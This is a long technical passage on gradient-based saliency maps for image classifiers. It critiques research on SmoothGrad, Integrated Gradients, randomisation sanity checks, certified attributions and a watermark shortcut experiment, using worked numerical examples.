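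They did find a maximum for ResNet-50 on real photographs, but they blended each photograph with noise instead of adding noise to it, so the photograph faded as $\sigma$ increased. That fading alone could produce a maximum. The standard scale may still be a useful convention, since everyone who follows it will get the same kind of map, but the theory doesn't show that it recovers the most information about the model.

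Their other proposal, SpectralLens, averages the squared-gradient maps over all smoothing scales from 0 to 1. The result depends on the range of scales and the weight each one gets, rather than on a single $\sigma$. Mehrpanah and colleagues call these weights an "explanation prior" and say they chose equal weights for simplicity.

A companion map, ArgLens, shows the $\sigma$ at which each pixel's score is highest, which is meant to indicate how fine the model's dependence on the pixel is. For a single wave, that interpretation is wrong. Whatever the wave's frequency, the score is highest at $\sigma=0$ if the pixel is near a steep part of the wave, and keeps rising with $\sigma$ if it is near a peak or trough.

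Neither proposal improved the deletion score (lower is better) on ImageNet. SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.157 with the usual $\sigma$ of 10 per cent of the pixel range, 0.187 with the standard scale and 0.169 when averaged over scales. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the standard scale helped on Food101, a collection of food photographs, and suggest that it adapts to the data.

### Changing signs in Integrated Gradients

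Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a path instead of over random noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the sign of the average can depend on how far the path extends, and conclude that a negative score does not necessarily mean a negative contribution.

The ripple, for example, contributes nothing to the output at $x_2=0$. If the baseline is $x_2=0.039$, where the ripple adds 0.05, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of −0.05. If the baseline is 0.118, where the ripple subtracts 0.05, the score is +0.05. At a baseline of about 0.079, the score is zero.

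All three scores are correct comparisons with their own baselines, so a reader who knows the baseline can interpret the sign. Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared gradients, partly because maps with opposite signs cancel when added. But squaring discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, which may be the main thing an explanation needs to show when a classifier has to distinguish a gazelle from an antelope.

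### Smoothing as a series of derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reach what seems to be the opposite conclusion about SmoothGrad. They expand the gradient around the input as a Taylor series and average it over the noise. The odd powers of the noise cancel. For one input, this leaves

$$f'(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}f'''(x)+\frac{\sigma^4}{8}f^{(5)}(x)+\dots$$

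They find no term in the series that corresponds to smoothing, and conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They suggest that its maps may look better because higher-order derivatives are related to good explanations.

But the whole series is the smoothing. For the ripple at $x_2=0$ it is

$$2\Big(1-800\sigma^2+\frac{(800\sigma^2)^2}{2}-\dots\Big),$$

which is the Taylor series of $2e^{-800\sigma^2}$, the score that the filter gives. The higher-order derivatives are there to cancel the fine wave. Their presence isn't evidence that they carry extra information about the model.

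The series also describes real networks poorly. At $\sigma=0.1$, its first terms are 2, −16 and 64, although the sum is less than 0.001. It works even less well for ReLU networks, because their second and higher derivatives are zero except at the corners. For a single ReLU at $x=0.1$, the series gives exactly 1, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.2$ gives 0.69 because some noisy copies land on the flat side. The series uses the derivatives of the network itself, and a ReLU network isn't smooth, even though neural networks can approximate any smooth function, as Seo and colleagues note.

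Their more useful result is that VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient at the input, only on higher-order derivatives. VarGrad therefore gives every input of a linear model a score of zero, however large that input's weight.

### Agreement between retrained networks

A fine dependence may be an accident of one training run. If so, removing it should make the maps of different networks more alike. If the outputs of two networks never differ by more than $\delta$, Stein's lemma implies that their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most about $0.8\,\delta/\sigma$. Their plain gradients can still differ by any amount, because even a tiny oscillation in the output can have a very steep slope. For example, if one network computes $x_1$ and another computes $x_1+0.05\sin(40x_2)$, their gradient maps differ by up to 2. At $\sigma=0.1$, the bound for their SmoothGrad maps is 0.4, and the actual difference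 is under 0.001. Certified smoothing uses similar reasoning to guarantee how much two maps must have in common.

Ye and Farnia prove a more detailed result about training. They ask how much a map can change if someone replaces one example in the training data. Their upper limit for SmoothGrad is the limit for the plain gradient multiplied by

$$\Big(\frac{A}{\sigma}\Big)^{1/(\beta c+1)},$$

where $A$ depends on the sizes of the network's weights, $\beta$ on how abruptly the slope of the training loss can change, and $c$ on the size of the training steps. More smoothing lowers the limit, though more slowly than $1/\sigma$ when $\beta c$ is large. When $\sigma$ is smaller than $A$, the factor is greater than 1, even though SmoothGrad is then close to the plain gradient. The result is therefore a reason to expect better stability at large $\sigma$, and it doesn't show how much better.

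They also prove that the distance between the SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient map, which they call the fidelity error, is at most proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of input values. They describe a trade-off between stability and fidelity, but "fidelity" here only means closeness to the plain gradient, as it does in the explanation gap of Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues. For the network that outputs the larger of two pixels, smoothing changed the map from (1, 0) to (0.503, 0.497). This increased the fidelity error but arguably made the map a better description of the network.

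To test the trade-off, Ye and Farnia split a training set in two, trained a network on each part, and compared the networks' maps for the same test images. They did this with ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. As $\sigma$ increased, the two networks' maps moved closer together and further from the plain gradient. Ten ImageNet networks, each trained on a different part of the data, showed the same pattern.

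Part of this closeness could be trivial, because these tests measured plain distance. If smoothing halves every score in both maps, the distance between them also halves, though they agree no better. SSIM and the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels are more informative. The table gives both for 512 ImageNet images, before and after smoothing at 15 per cent of the pixel range. Overlap is the number of pixels in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 500 of at least one.

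| Networks compared | Method | SSIM | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different data | Plain gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different data | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| ResNet50, different data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | Plain gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
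| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most cases, but the overlap was very small to begin with. For the two ResNet50s trained on different data, an overlap of 0.122 means that they shared about 109 of their top 500 pixels, up from about 57. About 5 would be expected by chance. Almost four fifths of the highest-scoring pixels still differed, which suggests that much of the variation between training runs is too coarse for this amount of smoothing to remove.

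The benefit may also depend on how it is measured, since SmoothGrad did not improve the signal-to-noise ratio of Integrated Gradients in tests by Woerl and colleagues.

Ye and Farnia recommend more smoothing for discovering facts about the world and less for finding out why a particular network made a mistake. This advice is sensible if the accidents of training are mostly fine dependences, but it would be bad advice for the stained cells, where the fact to be discovered is itself a fine dependence.

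### Does smoothing make maps less faithful?

Insertion and deletion scores give some evidence of what smoothing removes, which distance from the plain gradient can't show. In the FORGrad experiments, SmoothGrad scored somewhat better than the plain gradient on all three networks, which suggests that moderate smoothing helps.

SmoothGrad does less well against other methods. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared six methods on six ImageNet networks, using 50 noisy copies and a $\sigma$ of 10 per cent for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad had a lower max-sensitivity than Integrated Gradients on every network, but it had the worst insertion score of the six methods. On ResNet101, its max-sensitivity was 0.14, against 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, and its insertion score was 0.18, against 0.40.

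This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the distance from a baseline. SmoothGrad's advantage in stability is also doubtful, because max-sensitivity depends on the size of a method's scores. When Myana and colleagues measured the change relative to the size of the map and the input, SmoothGrad was less stable than Integrated Gradients on two of the six networks, including ResNet101.

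### Resemblance to another network's map

In practice SmoothGrad uses a limited number of noisy copies, and this number also affects the map. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared the SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with the plain gradient maps of a robust ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial changes. The robust network's gradient maps show clean outlines without any smoothing. The two networks differ considerably, with ImageNet accuracies of 76 per cent for the ordinary one and 56 per cent for the robust one.

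As the number of copies rose from 0 to 800, with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.15, the ordinary network's maps became steadily more similar to the robust network's. The average SSIM over 1,735 photographs increased by a factor of up to about 1.4. The trend was the same for two other measures and for another pair of networks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377.

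Bansal and colleagues warn that this can mislead people, and they are right about the practical danger. Someone who sees a clean outline may think the network responds to the object's outline and ignores tiny changes to single pixels. The ordinary network is still sensitive to such changes, though the map no longer shows it.

The resemblance might still reflect a real property of the blurred model. Averaging over noise makes a function less sensitive to small pixel changes, and adversarial training aims for the same property, so the two models' gradients may be alike for that reason. Or both maps may just be less speckled, which could raise SSIM whatever they highlight. One could test this by comparing each SmoothGrad map with the robust network's map for a different photograph. If the similarity rose just as much, the increase would come from the general look of the maps.

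The random error in an averaged score is about the standard deviation of the gradient across the noisy copies, divided by the square root of the number of copies. For the ripple at $\sigma=0.1$, the standard deviation is about 1.4. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, but with 50 copies the error here is about 0.2, roughly 300 times the true score of 0.0007. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 20,000 copies. Speckle that remains in a SmoothGrad map after averaging can therefore come from the noise that the method itself added.

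A larger $\sigma$ can make this worse, because the gradients then vary more across the noisy copies. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad maps became noisier as $\sigma$ increased from 0.1 to 0.3, while the robust network's maps became smoother. Random error could explain this.

### What a paper should disclose

A SmoothGrad map is hard to interpret and impossible to reproduce without its settings, including the unit of the smoothing scale $\sigma$. Many programs rescale pixel values before they reach the network, often so that black and white are about 4.4 apart instead of 1. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 is then 10 per cent of the range if the noise is added before rescaling, but about 2 per cent if it is added after. For the function with the ripple, if its inputs run from 0 to 1, $x_1$ ranks first with smoothing at 10 per cent of the range and $x_2$ ranks first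 at 2 per cent.

A paper should also say whether it averaged signed gradients, absolute values or squares, since these can lead to opposite conclusions. It should give the number of noisy copies and show how much the map changes when recomputed with new noise. It should report any blurring of the finished map, which removes spatial detail that SmoothGrad leaves in place.

How researchers chose $\sigma$ matters as much as its value. If they tried several values and kept the map that best outlined the gazelle, the outline partly reflects their choice and can't serve as evidence that the network recognises gazelles by shape. Showing the plain gradient next to maps at several values of $\sigma$ avoids this problem and lets readers see which features appear at only one value.

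Finally, researchers who use SmoothGrad should report the blurred model's prediction. The network already computes a score for every noisy copy, so averaging these scores takes almost no extra computation. If the network classifies the original photograph as a gazelle but most of the noisy copies as something else, the SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a function that may not classify the photograph as a gazelle.

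## Does a stable saliency map show that the explanation is right?

Some stable saliency maps are right and others are wrong, and the same is true of unstable maps, so stability and correctness have to be checked separately. A map is right here if it is faithful to what it should measure, either sensitivity or contribution. Smoothing can make a map almost perfectly stable, but a blank map, which explains nothing, is even more stable.

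### Four combinations

The plain gradient map of a linear model, such as the investment formula, is stable and right because the model's sensitivities are the same for every input. The suppressor model's map is equally stable and also right about the model, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a description of the label.

A saliency map that always highlights a round patch in the middle of the picture is stable, but it is wrong as an explanation because it doesn't depend on the classifier. Photographers tend to centre their subject, so the patch would often cover the gazelle and look sensible. A blurred edge map has the same fault, though less obviously. It follows the outline of each new gazelle and barely changes when pixel noise is added, but it would look the same for a classifier that used only the grass.

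An unstable map can be right. For example, a model might predict the load at which a chain of two links breaks as $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the links. If these are 500 and 501 kilograms, the plain gradient map is (1, 0), because only strengthening the weaker link raises the breaking load. If a second measurement gives 501 and 500, the map is (0, 1). The prediction is 500 kilograms both times, and both maps are correct for changes smaller than a kilogram.

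Scores drawn at random for each picture are unstable and wrong. SmoothGrad's scores can be almost as random when it uses too few noisy copies, as with the sine ripple, where the random error was much larger than the true score.

Stability is therefore not sufficient for a correct explanation, and it is not necessary when the question is about one particular input, such as which link to strengthen today.

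### When an explanation has to be stable

There is still a good argument for stability, because people usually want to make general claims about the classifier, not claims about one exact array of pixel values. They want to say that it recognises gazelles by their horns, or that it relies on the edge of a tumour. If slightly different sensor noise moves the map from the horns to the grass, someone who had taken the picture a moment later would have drawn the opposite conclusion, so a single map of this kind can't support a general claim about the model.

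A saliency map must be stable to support any claim that goes beyond the input it came from. Such claims include generalizations about a whole class of images, advice based on measurements that contain error, and comparisons between two patients or two visits. In these comparisons, a difference between the maps means little unless it exceeds the difference between maps from two scans of the same patient. Stability is not necessary for describing how the model responds around one exact input, or for finding the smallest change that would alter a prediction.

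A general claim requires a map to be stable only in the features the claim describes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise can replace most of a map's highest-scoring pixels without changing its overall shape. Such noise would undermine a claim that the network used a dog's left eye, but not necessarily a claim that it used the dog. Many unstable maps together can also support a general claim. For example, one gradient map could not show that a chain's strength depends on whichever link is weaker, but the maps of many chains would.

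### Randomising the weights and the labels

A stability test changes something that should not affect the saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead changed something that should affect the maps a great deal and checked whether it did.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing each new map with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A fully randomised network has lost everything it learned, so a map that looks the same before and after can't show what the network learned.

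Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

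Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication, because the input's own structure dominates the product. A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an image of a digit has four fifths of its pixels black, encoded as 0, and the rest equally bright. Multiplying it by each of two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps in which the black pixels score 0. These shared zeros alone give the absolute scores a rank correlation of about 0.98. If the signs are kept, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and the correlation is 0.

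In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of them. These networks can only guess the labels of new pictures. The networks' gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed considerably from those of properly trained networks. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0, and the digit remained recognisable in the Integrated Gradients maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that only two of the methods passed both tests completely.

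The maps that changed least also looked most like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model at all. Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to show how edges get into a map. It slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over the picture, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the derivative for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

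where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In an even area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active ReLUs and therefore the same score. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the score. The edges appear even if the filter is random.

This edge-like map is the exact gradient of the network, so a saliency map can look like an edge map and still be correct. But the example also suggests that a map could stay stable under noise because strong edges do, whether or not the network has been trained.

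### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can determine the result of a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit simply because it is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps can then be alike even if the attribution method works perfectly.

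In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over the tasks $t$ from which a picture $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(M(x;f_t)-M(x;f')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

Here $M(x;f_t)$ is the map for a network trained on task $t$, and $M(x;f')$ is the map for a random network. If $\Lambda$ is far from zero, the method's maps depend on training.

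They then designed tasks for which a random network should give the wrong map. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object on a trained network, but highlighted both photographs on a random one.

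These examples show that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model. But they are selected maps judged by eye, and they don't show that the method is informative on ordinary photographs. If a map looks the same with random weights, for whatever reason, a viewer can't use it to tell whether the network has learned anything. The revised test is also easy to pass, since a difference on one plausible task may be enough. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

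The order of randomisation is also a problem, because starting at the output leaves the lower layers trained until the last stages. If a lower layer responds strongly to the bird's outline, that response still affects the output through the random layers above it, so a correct map should still show the outline. The comparison avoids this problem only when every layer is random.

A method that returned new random numbers each time would also pass the randomisation test, because its maps before and after randomisation would be completely different. The speckle in plain gradient maps helps them pass in the same way. Ye and Farnia found little similarity even between the gradient maps of two properly trained ResNet50s. Low similarity between the maps of a trained and a random network is therefore weak evidence unless it is clearly lower than the similarity between the maps of two trained networks.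 Repeating the randomisation and averaging the maps over several noisy inputs would also reduce the role of chance.

Researchers still use the tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists both among its evaluation methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of an image classifier called HiT and found low similarity between the maps. It concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

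Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights in some way, not that the map is right. A plain gradient map with every sign reversed would be wrong wherever the gradient is not zero, but it would change with the weights exactly as much as the original. Failing is more informative, because it means that on this task the maps do not distinguish what the network learned from what comes from the image and the architecture.

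### Certified maps

Random sampling can miss the worst disturbance, so some researchers certify maps instead, proving a guarantee that holds for every disturbance up to a certain size.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average a map over all inputs within a distance $r$ of the picture. They prove that the cosine similarity between this average, $h(x)$, and the average for any picture within a distance $\epsilon$ is at least

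$$T=\frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2+M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

Here $M$ is an upper bound on the unsmoothed map, $V_S$ is the volume of the averaging ball, and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in only one of the two pictures' balls. As $r$ grows, the balls overlap more and the guaranteed similarity approaches 1. But in that limit the two pictures have the same map, much as all pictures share the fixed central patch.

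Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels instead. They treat attribution as segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class, with "important" and "not important" as the classes. The procedure works as follows:

1. Label the highest-scoring $K$ per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "not important".
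2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15 to the picture, and compute and label the map again. Do this for 100 noisy copies.
3. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the pixel would get this label in more than a share $\tau=0.75$ of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise abstain.

By a standard binomial calculation, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree, and more if the test corrects for checking some 50,000 pixels at once. A certified label then holds for every change to the picture with a length below

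$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A change shorter than $R$ moves the centre of the noise too little to turn a three-quarters majority into a minority.

This radius is small because it limits the length of the whole change. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, moving each by one step on the 0 to 255 scale gives a change of length 1.5, which is 15 times the radius. The random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues used, 8 steps per value, is about 120 times the radius. Maps may well remain stable under such noise, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

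Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 pictures. They also arranged photographs from different classes in 2 × 2 grids and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the photograph of the class being explained. The share expected by chance is a quarter.

The plain gradient shows that a saliency map's stability and localisation can differ widely. When it was computed for the input pixels of a ResNet-18, almost none of its labels could be certified, but the few pixels certified as important fell in the right photograph more reliably than those of any other backpropagation method. At the last layer, nearly all the labels could be certified, but the map was an almost constant grid and localised no better than chance. Guided backpropagation had the same result at the last layer. RISE and LRP best balanced stability and localisation.

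Deleting the certified pixels in the uninformative grids made the network's confidence fall steeply, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness. Anani and colleagues suspect that removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network wherever the grid lies.

The share of certified pixels can also be misleading, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. If a method's scores are pure noise and $K$ is 5, any given pixel falls outside the top 5 per cent in 95 per cent of the copies, well above the required 75. With enough copies, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, and the share of certified pixels would be 100 per cent. The share certified as important is more useful.

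The number of copies also matters when $\tau$ is high. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, certification fell to zero for every method, and they concluded they needed more samples. A pixel that gets the same label exactly 95 per cent of the time has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting it in all 100 copies. Since the test allows an error of only 0.1 per cent, even agreement across all 100 copies could not certify a pixel.

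The certificate therefore guarantees that the labels in the smoothed, thresholded map will not change within the radius. It does not cover the original scores or show whether the network uses the pixels labelled important. The fixed central patch, for example, would be fully certified at any radius.

### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in an Explanation Reliability Index. For each kind they measure the drift $\Delta$, the average distance between the original explanation and the explanation after a harmless change, and convert it to a score:

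$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The changes are small noise in the input, duplicated features, further training of the model, a slight shift in the data, and the step from one moment to the next in a time series. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting both the average score and the lowest, so that the average does not hide a serious failure.

Taking the lowest score doesn't penalize an explanation that never changes, because such an explanation scores 1 on everything. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and compare stability over time with usefulness, which they measure by $R^2$, the share of variation that a simple model can predict from the features an explanation ranks highest.

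| Explanation | Drift over time | Reliability | Usefulness ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends on the label only | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average map for every input | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The table supports only the claim that it isn't sufficient. The most useful of the four explanations is the least reliable, so at least this kind of reliability can't be necessary.

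Other results also raise doubts about the index. On recordings of brain activity, Integrated Gradients had a drift over time of 0.0236, which Sengupta and colleagues present as high temporal coherence. Their random baseline had a drift of only 0.0042, so by this measure random scores are steadier than Integrated Gradients, as they were on the other two datasets. One drift value for SHAP is −0.29, but an average distance cannot be negative. The top-scoring method, MCIR, comes from the same researchers and has zero drift "by construction", so its score is not an experimental finding.

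The test for duplicated features can even penalise a correct map. Suppose two identical inputs each contribute 5 to a prediction of 10, so the correct map is (5, 5). The index drops the duplicate's score and compares the remaining 5 with the 10 that a single merged input would receive, so the correct map registers drift. A map of (10, 0) wrongly gives the first input all the credit but shows no drift.

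Saliency maps of photographs can also be stable without being faithful. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for stability both under noise and during training. Yet its maps mainly highlighted edges, and the network's confidence did not fall steadily when Sengupta and colleagues deleted the highlighted pixels. They accept that such a map can be reliable without being accurate.

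### Measuring importance separately

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, keep the two questions apart from the start. They write that consistent maps may be useful but do not reveal how much the highlighted pixels matter to the model. To measure importance, they add a small multiple of the map $a$ to the picture, repeatedly:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+0.1\,a$$

Nielsen and colleagues consider a map more faithful the faster the network's accuracy falls, and they use a map of random noise as the baseline. Their method avoids blacking out pixels, which they blame for the contradictory results of insertion and deletion tests. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients ranked first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion, while Grad-CAM ranked last on deletion and first on insertion.

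On CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. Nielsen and colleagues recommend the plain gradient as the main attribution method.

But the test favours the gradient almost by definition. For a small step of a given length, no direction changes a model's output faster than the gradient. If a model's slopes for two inputs are 3 and 4, a step of length 0.1 along the gradient changes the output by 0.5, while the same step in the second input alone changes it by 0.4. The test also favours maps with large scores, unless all maps have the same overall size. The Grad-CAM results may not apply to its normal use, because Nielsen and colleagues computed it at the first convolutional layer instead of the last.

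EvalAttAI therefore measures sensitivity, so a map that correctly shows contributions can still fail it. For the saturated function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, Integrated Gradients correctly attributes the entire output of 1 to the input. Adding a tenth of that attribution moves $x$ to 2.1, where the output is still 1, so the map would fail the test.

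## When the right answer is known, do saliency maps find it?

EvalAttAI and the deletion test both evaluate a saliency map by altering a picture and recording how the network responds, so their results depend on how the picture is altered. Known-answer tests avoid this problem by using data that researchers build themselves, so the researchers know in advance which features carry information about the label. But which of those features a network uses depends on its training, so a careful test also checks the trained network's behaviour.

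### A watermark on cats and dogs

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and others applied LRP to a network that sorted pictures of horses and cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The case became a popular argument that saliency maps can reveal shortcuts. Clark and colleagues asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

They used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and added a pale, translucent logo near the top of some. In the class-linked version of the data, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the logo. In the balanced version, half of each did. A third version had no logos. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five splits and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUC.

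| Training data | Class-linked test | Balanced test | Test without logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No logos | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The class-linked networks use the logo, because their AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the logo no longer predicts the class. They also use the animals, since they still reach 0.86 on pictures without logos.

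To measure how strongly a map $M$ highlights the logo, Clark and colleagues define its relative importance:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean of }|M|\text{ over the logo's pixels}}{\text{mean of }|M|\text{ over all pixels}}$$

A value of 1 means that the logo's pixels score no higher than average, and a value of 2 means that they score twice as high. The researchers computed this number for 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the logo. They had listed five hypotheses about what drives importance, with the results each one predicts:

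| Hypothesis | Predicted importance of the logo's area |
|---|---|
| Information about the label | Highest for class-linked networks, with or without the logo |
| Suppression | Much higher for balanced networks than for those trained without logos |
| Novelty | High only when networks trained without logos are given one |
| Conspicuousness | Higher when the logo is present, for all networks |
| None of these, or a mixture | No single pattern |

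The first prediction covers pictures without the logo because the logo always appears in the same place, so its absence is evidence for "cat" in a class-linked network. The second prediction is based on the idea that a balanced network may use the logo's pixels to subtract the logo from the picture beneath it, as the suppressor model subtracts a disturbance.

The study covered five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, αβ-LRP, deconvolution and Gradient SHAP. The αβ variant of LRP treats positive and negative contributions separately. Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture. The table gives the logo's relative importance with the logo present / absent, averaged over cats and dogs.

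| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | Training without logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 / 1.05 | 1.29 / 1.05 | 1.77 / 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 / 1.11 | 1.68 / 1.04 | 2.38 / 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 / 1.11 | 1.67 / 1.04 | 2.32 / 1.18 |
| ε-LRP | 1.91 / 1.16 | 1.71 / 1.07 | 2.25 / 1.20 |
| αβ-LRP | 2.03 / 1.01 | 1.70 / 0.98 | 3.03 / 1.14 |

The logo's conspicuousness fits these numbers best. Depending on the method, the logo's presence explains 45 to 67 per cent of the variance in relative importance, while whether the training was class-linked or balanced explains only 2 to 3 per cent. A Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network, gives 1.69 with the logo and 1.06 without it. The results were similar when the logo's position varied.

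The networks that never saw a logo in training have the highest values. Someone who treated a bright logo in a saliency map as a sign of a shortcut would suspect these networks most, even though they cannot have learned a shortcut from the logo.

### How much the maps depend on the network

The table supports a weaker claim than Clark and colleagues' conclusion that the maps mostly reflect low-level properties of the picture and are largely independent of the model.

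The figure of 2 to 3 per cent combines pictures with and without the logo. Training makes little difference to the pictures without it, and the large gap between the two groups adds variance that training can't explain. Among pictures with the logo, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between class-linked and balanced training explains roughly 9 to 19 per cent of the variance.

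If the Integrated Gradients values are roughly normally distributed, a random picture's value from the class-linked networks would exceed one from the balanced networks about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The maps therefore depend on what the networks learned, but too weakly to help a user who has only one network, especially since a single network's values would vary more than these averages over five.

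The measure also discards the signs of the scores. Suppose the logo's two pixels contribute +3 and +3 to the "dog" score in one network, and +3 and −3 in another. Their average absolute score is 3 in both networks, but the logo's total contribution is 6 in the first and 0 in the second. A logo linked to a class should change this total. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) warns that comparisons of attribution methods depend heavily on how researchers process the finished maps and which of the model's outputs they explain. This experiment didn't test signed maps, which might have failed too.

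A novel logo may also affect the output. The AUC of the networks trained without logos falls from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on the balanced test and 0.85 on the class-linked test. Most logos in the class-linked test are on dogs, so a logo that raised the "dog" score would tend to improve the AUC. The drop suggests that the logo pushes these networks towards "cat" on average, so a map that highlights the logo may describe them correctly. One could check this by measuring how far the logo moves each picture's score and whether the maps highlight the logo more when the score moves further.

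All the networks had the same simple architecture with three convolutional layers, and Clark and colleagues ran the attribution methods with default settings, which often follow the developers' recommendations. They kept the defaults partly for consistency with Lapuschkin's study, and they add that real applications usually lack the annotations needed to tune a method towards the right object. Using a single architecture and default settings is reasonable, but it limits what the study can establish about saliency maps in general.

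It does establish that these unsigned maps are poor at identifying informative features. They highlight the logo strongly whether or not it is related to the label, and a shortcut detector has to distinguish those cases. The maps may still describe the model accurately, because if a balanced network uses the logo as a suppressor, a map that highlights it is faithful.

### Inverted colours and changes of lightness

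The logo is both bright and full of sharp edges. To find out which matters, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pixel values inverted, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures looked the same, the newly trained networks were about as accurate, and the edge filter gave the same result.

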